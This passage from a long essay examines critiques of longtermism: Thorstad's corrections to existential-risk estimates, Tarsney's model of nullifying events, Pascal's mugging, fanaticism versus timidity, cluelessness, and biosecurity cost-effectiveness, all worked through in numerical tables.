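A civilisation spread across many planets could survive the loss of any one of them. Thorstad agrees that this would protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A superintelligence that could take over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars, and people who released an engineered virus on Earth could also send it to Mars.

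Distance would better protect settlements around different stars, because nothing travels faster than light and a distant settlement might have years to prepare. Thorstad thinks settling other stars is many millennia away, which is too late because the time of perils has to be short. If it took only ten centuries, humanity would have about an 11% chance of surviving that long at a 20% risk per century. The one-tenth cut would still be worth 27v if the risk then fell to 0.01% per century, but almost nothing if reaching that safety took five millennia.

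### An AI that keeps the peace

The argument most relevant to rationalists is that if people build a superintelligence that shares their goals, it might protect them from all other risks. *High risk, low reward* leaves this argument aside in a footnote.

Rendall develops this reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, arguing that the danger from superintelligence may be confined to a single transition. The danger may also never arise, if superintelligence is impossible.

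Eliminating one large risk does not by itself make the future long. Suppose existential risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, and that AI accounts for one in ten. If the danger from AI disappeared after this century, the remaining risks would still total about 7% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 0.2v, which is twice its value under constant risk but far from astronomical.

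The AI would also have to suppress the other dangers permanently. Rendall thinks a benign superintelligence with a lasting advantage over all its rivals might do that, and that this isn't wildly unlikely. But an AI strong enough to stop every engineered plague and war would also be strong enough to enforce whatever its makers wanted, including a tyranny. The more thoroughly it removed the risk of extinction, the more the value of the future would depend on who had built it and why.

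### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations.

The first correction concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point over a long period. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But if the risk is constant, it has to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

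Nobody alive today can control the risk in every future century, so Thorstad describes existential risk as a problem of cooperation between generations. If the goal is an average risk of one in a million per century, a single century with a one-in-ten risk uses up the allowance for 100,000 centuries. Later generations may be no more willing than ours to make sacrifices, and we have no way to punish them if they refuse.

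The second correction accounts for background risk, the danger from everything a project does not address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would remove 1% of the biological risk and that, without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Their three methods gave very different estimates of that risk. The table shows the lowest cost per year of life under each method, before and after Thorstad's corrections.

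| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original cost per year of life | With a total existential risk of 20% per century | If the project also affects only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.00014 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.00008 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health programmes. Together, the two corrections raise the estimated costs about 2,000-fold, which moves all three estimates from below the benchmark to above it. If the total risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, the middle estimate is $1,800.

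These corrections depend on the assumption that the total risk stays the same. If humanity would be safe after this century, Bostrom's figure and the original biological estimates are roughly right, because preventing a catastrophe now would secure nearly the whole future. It is fair to call those estimates mistakes to the extent that they did not state or defend the assumption of later safety, but the corrections provide no separate evidence against that assumption.

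Even without a catastrophe, far fewer people may be born than longtermists expect. Longtermists usually estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, while demographers ask how many children people will choose to have. Fertility has fallen to about 2.3 births per woman worldwide and is well below two in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66. In that case, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with the 50 million billion MacAskill had suggested.

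If the future holds 30 billion lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 people alive today and 30,000 future people. Counting the future people raises the amount worth spending on that reduction from $32 million to about $150 million, but the expected value is no longer astronomical.

Thorstad considers the usual objections to the projection. Groups with many children might come to dominate the population, but fertility is falling in those groups too, and children do not reliably inherit their parents' views on family size. Technology might make parenthood easier, but washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These replies are good reasons to expect a smaller population in the next few centuries, but much weaker evidence that fertility will stay below two children per woman for thousands of years, through changes in culture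 and medicine that nobody can foresee.

The projection also leaves out digital minds, which people could copy in any number. Thorstad notes that someone who values a large population might therefore care more about the safety of digital minds than of humans. This again raises Hendrycks's worry that adding up welfare could favour replacing humans.

### Events that erase our influence

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long the effects of present actions have to last. He compares two ways to spend $1 million: public health programmes that would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, and work that could slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

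He makes a deliberately low estimate of that increase. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

After those thousand years, an "exogenous nullifying event" could make the gift irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and built a civilisation in our place. In either case, it would no longer matter whether humanity had survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the expected benefit is:

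p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, V(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then.

Tarsney assumes that if humanity stays on Earth, V(t) is always six billion years of healthy life per year. Multiplying by p gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that the influence lasts. To match the health programmes, the influence has to last more than 80 million years on average, so r must be below about 1.2 in 100 million.

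In a more optimistic version, settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so the influence doesn't have to last nearly as long. The gift to prevent extinction is better if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century.

| Nullifying events per year | Benefit relative to health programmes, on Earth | Benefit relative to health programmes, with space settlement |
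|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 47 million |

Thorstad objects that settlers would not move on as soon as they arrived. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before its people travel the five light-years to the next star, expansion is 20 times slower and r has to be about a tenth as high.

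An error in the other direction could be much larger. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion and the Solar System eventually supports 100 times as much value as the Earth does today, the gift is the better option as long as r is below 0.6% a year, even if nobody settles other stars. Tarsney's figures show which assumptions matter, but they aren't enough to determine whether a particular donation is worthwhile.

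His model also gives a reason to prefer preventing extinction to reforming institutions or values. Later generations can undo a reform, or might have made it anyway, while extinction is very hard to reverse. This counts against some of the work MacAskill recommends in *Better Futures*, unless AI makes it possible to entrench values permanently.

### How much credence lasting safety deserves

Thorstad's critics reply that the time of perils hypothesis does not have to be probable. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10% chance that a civilisation saved from one catastrophe would reach it. Preventing the catastrophe is then only about 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, and an estimate with dozens of zeros is still very large after being divided by 100.

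The same reasoning applies to the one-tenth cut. Suppose the risk either falls to 0.01% after this century or stays at 20% forever:

| Credence that the risk will fall | Value of a one-tenth cut this century |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3v |
| 1% | 2.1v |
| 10% | 20v |
| 100% | 200v |

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, draws the general lesson that showing the stakes are probably low does not show that they are low in expectation. Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the same argument, but calls the arguments for it inconclusive in the later version. Either verdict is compatible with a credence of 10% in the hypothesis.

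Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that critics are assigning convenient probabilities instead of giving evidence. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and he sees no reason to give it a 1% chance. The version of the time of perils that yields astronomical value combines several strong claims, each of which makes the whole less probable: risk is very high now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay low for perhaps a million years.

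Chappell replied in the comments that the time of perils is far more credible than Carol's dictatorship, and that seems right. The claims also support one another, because a civilisation able to make itself 10,000 times safer would probably know how to stay safe. And people who expect a catastrophe this century already accept that the risk is high now.

A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* pointed out that the future also remains enormously valuable if the risk falls gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. Suppose it is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity would then survive for an average of about 1,700 of the next 10,000 centuries, compared with four at a constant 20%. The one-tenth cut would be worth about 40v.

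Rendall puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that it was his subjective judgement, and that 0.5% seemed too low. The choice within that range, which spans a factor of 100, therefore depends on intuition. Rendall also objects that most catastrophes would leave survivors. People's choices about the climate could affect those survivors, and other species, for thousands of years, so some long-term work remains worthwhile even if our civilisation is unlikely to last.

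The strongest part of Thorstad's case is that a high risk of extinction does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable. The value also depends heavily on when the risk is high. His simple model assumes the same risk in every century, so a higher estimate for this century also shortens the expected future. If the risk can vary between centuries, pessimism about later centuries weakens the argument for prevention, but pessimism about this one can strengthen it. With a 90% risk this century and 0.01% in each later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 900v.

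Many rationalists hold this combination of views, because they think superintelligence will either destroy humanity or make it secure. Thorstad's objection has limited force for them, but much more against a general appeal to the size of the future made to people with no particular view about AI. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* similarly argued that the revised argument requires belief in a technology that could remove nearly all other dangers, which people who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to accept.

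Thorstad's remaining reply is that credences multiply. He tries to "shed zeroes" from longtermist estimates with one objection after another. In a forum discussion, he granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils leaves astronomical value on many assumptions. But someone who answers every objection by saying that a small chance is enough must apply all the discounts together, for the time of perils, a large population, the total view and the project's success, and each one lowers the expected value further.

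If space settlement has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and, given settlement, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the rate of nullifying events is one in a million or less, Tarsney's figures make the $1 million gift to prevent extinction at least 47 times as good in expectation as the health programmes. But nearly all of that advantage comes from the case in which both conditions hold and the gift prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened. That case has a probability of about one in 50 billion billion, whereas the health programmes would almost certainly have saved hundreds of people.

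## Very small probabilities and effects nobody can foresee

A $1 million gift with one chance in 50 trillion of preventing human extinction will almost certainly achieve nothing. Someone who maximises expected value should still give the money if the future at stake is large enough. Many people who accept the rest of the argument balk at this conclusion.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even the far smaller 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but unless the probability that it is true is less than one in 3↑↑↑↑3, refusing to pay leads to at least one death in expectation.

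The number of victims in the mugger's threat can grow much faster than the threat's probability falls. In a standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, but a few symbols are enough to describe 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that followed such rules strictly and couldn't dismiss the mugger's threat. He had no solution, but said he would rather question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

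Some readers replied that the stranger might equally well kill people because he was paid. This reply works only if the two probabilities cancel exactly, since any difference between them still gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. Another response is to give claims of vast influence a probability that shrinks in proportion to the number of people affected. Yudkowsky described the drawback in a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*. Someone who reasoned this way would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared in the sky.

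The best-known version, Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal for his wallet. Pascal values the money in it at one happy day, and he thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. That promise is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

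Pascal is more sensible earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. Yudkowsky thinks the same scepticism is enough to reject Bostrom's final offer, because he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers. In his view, the paradox arises only when the numbers are too large for any reasonable scepticism to offset, and nothing in the visible universe is that large.

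In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour makes the problem more like a decision about charity by imagining a mugger whose argument relies on research about existential risk and humanity's potential. Suppose a stranger asks for $4,000, enough to save one life with bednets, and says the money will let him prevent human extinction. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, an expected-value maximiser should pay if the chance that he is right exceeds one in a trillion trillion.

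### The chance of making the difference

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison between Pascal's mugging and work on existential risk. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he argues that people dismiss gambles with huge payoffs as another Pascal's wager, although a large payoff doesn't make the probability small. He also rejects any argument for such work that multiplies a tiny probability by the value of a vast future. If people alive now live just before superintelligence arrives, he thinks some projects should have a moderate chance of affecting what happens, and projects with only a tiny chance aren't worth considering beside them.

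A single dollar still raises the probability of success only very slightly. Yudkowsky doesn't count that as Pascalian if the whole effort it supports has a serious chance of success. This defence weakens as people become more pessimistic. Someone who thought humanity had one chance in a million of surviving superintelligence, whatever anyone did, could not use this defence and might do better to work on other dangers.

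In April 2026, Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on government spending, criticised both those who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging and those who reply that it can't be one because the probability of doom is high. He argues that what matters is the probability that you make the difference. Thornley asks us to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is plainly a mugging, because handing over your wallet almost certainly won't affect the coin.

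Thornley thinks this probability is high enough in the case of AI, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. That is a reason to reject odds like the stranger's, but it doesn't give a figure, and reaching powerful people may not change what they do. A reader added that anyone with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one. Many people in AI safety believe that some respected projects in their field raise the risk, though they disagree about which ones. The relevant number is therefore the chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one.

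The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis compared small chances of preventing a catastrophe with precautions that nobody finds fanatical. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and far fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failure throughout their careers, though most will never need the training. Building inspectors guard against very rare disasters, and people vote in large elections though each voter may have less than one chance in a million of deciding the result. Lewis concludes that odds of one in a million or better shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging, but he leaves open what to do about much longer odds.

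Some of the projects that longtermists discuss meet this standard, but others are far below it.

| Project | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's programme for the US government, under $400 billion | At least 1 in 1,000 |
| AI safety, $1 billion (Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound) | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $10,000 share of that $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion |
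| Tarsney's $1 million gift | 1 in 50 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill similarly distinguish between a society and a single donor. They think that if cyclists who wear helmets are not being fanatical, neither is a society that spends billions on AI safety. They are less sure about a single donor, since people rarely base ordinary decisions on a one-in-ten-billion chance. Their nearest example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they doubt that people wear seat belts for that reason.

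Wearing a seat belt also differs from a one-off gift, such as a donation to an asteroid survey, because drivers do it repeatedly and the small chances of benefit add up. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying at one in a million per 500 miles of driving. Over 500,000 miles, that adds up to about one in 1,000, so the habit gives real protection even though no single trip matters much.

But the $10,000 gift is part of the $1 billion project. If 100,000 donors each refused to give because their own chance of making a difference was too low, they would turn down a project that looked reasonable as a whole. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) therefore finds it hard to reject mainstream longtermist projects without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at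 odds of one in a quadrillion.

A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that the quality of the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. Astronomers might use long observational records to calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance that a telescope will save humanity. Nobody has similar evidence for the claims of a man in an alley, and an invented probability could be wrong by many powers of ten. By this test, asteroid detection looks better than its odds suggest, while work on AI looks worse because its probability estimates, though larger, rest mostly on judgement.

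### Fifty thousand trades

Finding a consistent rule that permits sensible long shots and forbids absurd ones is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He keeps making such offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a thousandth of its current value.

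| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life and dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good such gambles are must have one of these features:

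- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. For any certain benefit, however great, some larger benefit is worth taking instead at any odds above zero.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the benefit can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Intransitivity.** One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

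Few philosophers want to give up transitivity. Someone who preferred each new ticket to the last, but the first ticket to the final one, could pay for a series of trades and end up with the ticket they started with. Those who keep transitivity must choose between fanaticism and timidity.

Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept, though it seems like common sense. Suppose you have a 10% chance of winning a raffle, and a machine will save 1,000 people if you win. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer repeats the offer, each time multiplying the main benefit by ten and saving one person fewer if there is a fault. After 1,000 changes, a fault means that nobody is saved, and the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people. Every change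 was an improvement, so the result should be much better than the original machine. Yet a timid person may have to say that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000.

The other main difficulty is that the value of an action could depend on events nobody can affect. One way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that additional happy lives matter less as the total approaches it. The value of saving a million people here would then depend on how many people flourish in galaxies we can never reach. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, which covers a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, it could even depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. A donor might therefore need to know about ancient history to choose between bednets and AI safety.

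The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different conclusion in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks that if a formal theory leads to paradox when values are huge, people may do without it, as they did for most of history. That is reasonable for the devil's tickets, but the case for putting the far future first depends on formal expected values. Someone who stops using them when the numbers become huge also loses the main reason to think that asteroid detection is 11 million times better than bednets.

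### Defending fanaticism

Wilkinson's main example in *In defence of fanaticism* is a donor who can either spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better option even if it has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of working, a conclusion that most people want to avoid.

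He answers the objection that this is absurd by noting that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people ignore risks they should consider, but they are weak evidence about odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, because nobody has enough experience with such odds to show which intuitions are mistaken.

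The philosopher Bradley Monton raises another objection. People often defend maximising expected value as a policy that works in the long run, but we live only once and may not live long enough for it to work. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because countless people make moral decisions, and if they all maximise expected value, the long shots will eventually succeed. That is true only if there are enough independent gambles. If eight billion people each took one gamble a day for a century at odds of one in 10²⁰, the chance that any of them succeeded would still be only about three in a million. And gambles on human survival aren't independent, since humanity has only one future.

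Wilkinson's stronger arguments are about consistency. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either let tiny changes in probability matter absurdly much or accept that multiplying all the values at stake by the same number can reverse which gamble is better. They also face the Egyptian problem. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have criticized that argument, and Wilkinson has since defended it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

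Even if fanaticism is correct, it doesn't clearly support the rationalists' priorities. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatical theory ranks any chance of an infinite benefit above every certain finite one. The chance of an infinite benefit would then tend to determine which option is best, and a donor would have to compare AI safety with positronium research and religions that promise eternal life. AI safety might also slightly raise the chance of an infinite benefit, but the 10²⁴ lives in the usual estimate would be irrelevant.

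The problem also affects people who are unsure which theory is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who deals with this uncertainty by maximising expected utility must become fanatical if they give fanaticism any credence at all.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The rule blocks both the mugger and the last of the devil's trades, but it requires choosing a cut-off. *Thresholds for Pascal’s Mugging?* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong, observes that people have argued much more about muggings than about where a principled threshold would lie.

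A threshold also makes the answer depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of extinction per century is about one in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, people should take the risk seriously if they measure it per century but ignore it if they measure it per minute. The same problem arises with benefits, such as a patient's even chance of living ten more years. Those years could go in so many slightly different ways that each one has a probability below one in a million. Applying the threshold to each version separately implies that the patient should be indifferent between living and dying.

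Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and giving almost no weight to the extreme ends, however finely one describes the outcomes in between. This solves the problem in the patient example but is still a kind of timidity. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or makes preferences circular, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

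Suppose a good version of the rule exists. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that longtermism would survive it. The effect depends largely on which probability is supposed to be too small:

- **The catastrophe.** Estimates of the risk from AI in the next century are mostly between 1% and 99%, so no reasonable threshold removes them.
- **The large future.** A donor who relies on a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will fill the Milky Way loses most of the expected lives. One who gives a one-in-1,000 chance to filling the Solar System still has 10²⁴ of them.
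- **The difference one makes.** With a threshold of one in a million, a $1 billion AI safety programme passes and asteroid detection fails. Whether a single donor passes depends on whether the rule applies to each gift or to the whole programme.

The threshold is harder to meet if it applies to the combined probability of these events. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and a one-in-1,000 chance of settling the Solar System combine to one in 100 million. A donor who ignored a probability that small would count only humanity's future on Earth, about 100 trillion lives. With that many lives at stake, AI safety is the only project Greaves and MacAskill considered for further spending that does better than bednets, so ignoring small probabilities would narrow the longtermist case to AI, the danger rationalists already care about most.

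An upper limit on utility, the number whose expectation one maximises, has a broader effect because it can remove most of the extra value of very large futures. Depending on the limit, survival could still be far more important than anything else a donor can affect. Kosonen has also pointed out that if people measure a world's value by adding up everyone's welfare, a limit on utility can lead them to choose a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some.

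The argument from danger to people now alive is much less exposed to these problems. It involves at most eight billion lives, so a donor who gives $4,000 to preventing extinction instead of to bednets needs a better than one-in-eight-billion chance of success to save more lives in expectation. That probability is still small for a single gift, but nobody can raise the stakes by positing a larger population.

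### Simple and complex cluelessness

Very small probabilities create another difficulty. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that if someone acts on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future, countless other possibilities matter just as much. Delaying a stranger on the way home might change which child the stranger conceives, and that child might become the wisest person who ever lives. Human extinction might make room for a happier species.

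Philosophers call our inability to judge such effects cluelessness. In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as a shopping trip, the choice will probably change who is born centuries from now, but the shopper has no reason to think that going out will lead to better people than staying at home. The possibilities are symmetrical, so they cancel in expectation, and the shopper can decide based on the foreseeable effects.

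In complex cases, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, so we can't assume the effects cancel out. Saving children with bednets may later make a country larger, richer or more crowded. Economic growth might make the world more stable or speed up dangerous technology. Research that makes AI systems easier to control could prevent a disaster, but it could also make the systems more profitable and encourage companies to build stronger ones sooner.

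Mogensen developed this into an argument against confident rankings of causes. Someone with very little evidence may be able to give only a range of probabilities. Under a common rule, one option is then definitely better only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Suppose a $4 million grant for AI safety might do anything from raising the risk of extinction by one in a million to lowering it by three in a million. Spending the same money on bednets would save about 1,000 people, leaving aside the long-run effects of the bednets.

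| Who counts | Lives saved by the grant, worst estimate | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people now alive | −8,000 | 24,000 |
| 100 trillion future people as well | about −100 million | about 300 million |

Neither row shows whether the grant is better than bednets. Counting more future people doesn't help, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. In this respect, cluelessness about whether a project does more good than harm is a deeper problem for the expected-value argument than a small chance of success, which a larger future can offset. Mogensen's argument also applies to bednets once we count their distant effects, so it doesn't show that donors should choose bednets instead.

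### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

Greaves and MacAskill answer several versions of the worry. They dismiss simple cluelessness because AI safety work has an intended effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to say that the work is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. Their answer is plausible for the field as a whole but less so for a particular project, given how much AI safety researchers disagree about which work is harmful.

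A second version concerns considerations nobody has thought of yet. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have spread Christianity by force, without any idea that science would matter so much. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can include a catch-all category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and that a decision can be rational given what one knows even if it turns out badly. But to use the category, one has to put some value on it, and the medieval longtermist could have had no idea whether it counted for or against spreading Christianity by force.

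They are more sympathetic to the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. To show what it would take to defeat their argument, they assume that there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that spending $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. AI safety spending would then save only 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable, though they say the issue is contentious. They also argue, with less confidence, that no reasonable range of probabilities should include an estimate that low. The estimates of the risk and the size of the future do look too pessimistic. But Mogensen's challenge is harder to rule out, because it needs only a range that extends slightly below zero.

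Some people are averse to ambiguity: they prefer known odds to unknown ones. Most would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. This aversion favors bednets over AI safety, because the effects of bednets are better known. Greaves and MacAskill think it is irrational, but they also argue that even an ambiguity-averse altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world goes, not in their own contribution. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black guarantees that you win, even though the odds of the second bet are unknown. Protection against pandemics may likewise have uncertain effects without making humanity's prospects more uncertain.

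### Setting unforeseeable effects aside

In a series of essays on unawareness that began in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the catch-all category doesn't solve the problem. He thinks we know so little about the possibilities we have missed, and about how our actions would affect them, that we can't say whether they are reasons for or against an action. If he is right, we often can't honestly estimate whether a project's total effect on the far future will be positive or negative.

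DiGiovanni and colleagues have explored a way to act despite this, which they call bracketing. Roughly, one sets aside the people for whom one can't tell whether an action is good or bad, and decides based on the others. A donor who buys bednets can't tell how this will affect people in the year 3000, but knows that it helps children who would otherwise die of malaria. Bracketing therefore gives the donor a reason to buy the nets without assuming that the distant effects cancel out.

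The result can depend on how one groups the people affected. A vaccine programme might help most residents of a city and harm a few whom nobody can identify in advance. The residents clearly benefit as a group, but the effect on some individuals may be unclear. Ignoring future people because their interests are hard to judge is also uncomfortably close to ignoring them because they are far away, although the reason is different.

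Bracketing most weakens arguments that depend on lives centuries from now. It would leave intact the case for protecting people alive today, provided there is good reason to think a project lowers their risk of dying. A rationalist who expects superintelligence within ten years can set aside effects in the distant future and still ask whether a halt to AI development, or better testing of AI systems, would keep today's children alive. There may be good evidence for some of these projects and none for others, since research meant to make AI safer could also bring the danger sooner.

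## Whether the risk can be lowered, and at what cost

Money spent on a danger that threatens everyone is poorly spent if nothing it buys reduces the danger. To compare safety work with bednets, a donor needs to know how much risk each dollar removes. The expected-value argument depends on this number more than on any other, and there is little evidence from which to estimate it.

### The pandemic estimate

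Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the probability of human extinction in a pandemic this century by about 1 in 2.2 million. If 10²⁴ lives are still to come, each $100 would save about 200 million of them in expectation. With 10¹⁴ future lives, it would save about 0.02, slightly fewer than the 0.025 saved by spending $100 on bednets.

The estimate multiplies a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction by a 1% cut in that risk. The material for both numbers comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who tried three ways of estimating the risk and called the results initial guesses. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Greaves and MacAskill leave that figure out as unreliable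 and combine the other two:

- **Dangerous research.** An earlier report put the yearly chance that an accident in US research on dangerous pathogens would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research happens in the United States. They then supposed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. That gives 1.6 to 80 chances in a million per century.
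- **Terrorism and war.** Attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about three times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. If that pattern holds all the way up to five billion deaths, if there is one attack a year, and if a tenth of the very worst attacks lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million. Together they come to about 190 in a million per century.

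Taking geometric means reproduces the 1 in 22,000. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the range from 1.6 to 80 becomes about 11, and combining 11 with 190 gives about 46 in a million. Greaves and MacAskill prefer this method because the highest estimate dominates an ordinary average. They note that an ordinary average would favour their conclusion. With 10¹⁴ future lives, using one is enough to reverse the comparison with bednets.

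| Risk of extinction from a pandemic this century | Lives saved per $100, with 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|
| 2% (conference survey) | 8 |
| 1 in 8,700 (ordinary averages) | 0.05 |
| 1 in 22,000 (geometric means) | 0.02 |
| 1 in 600,000 (lowest estimate) | 0.0007 |
| *Bednets, for comparison* | *0.025* |

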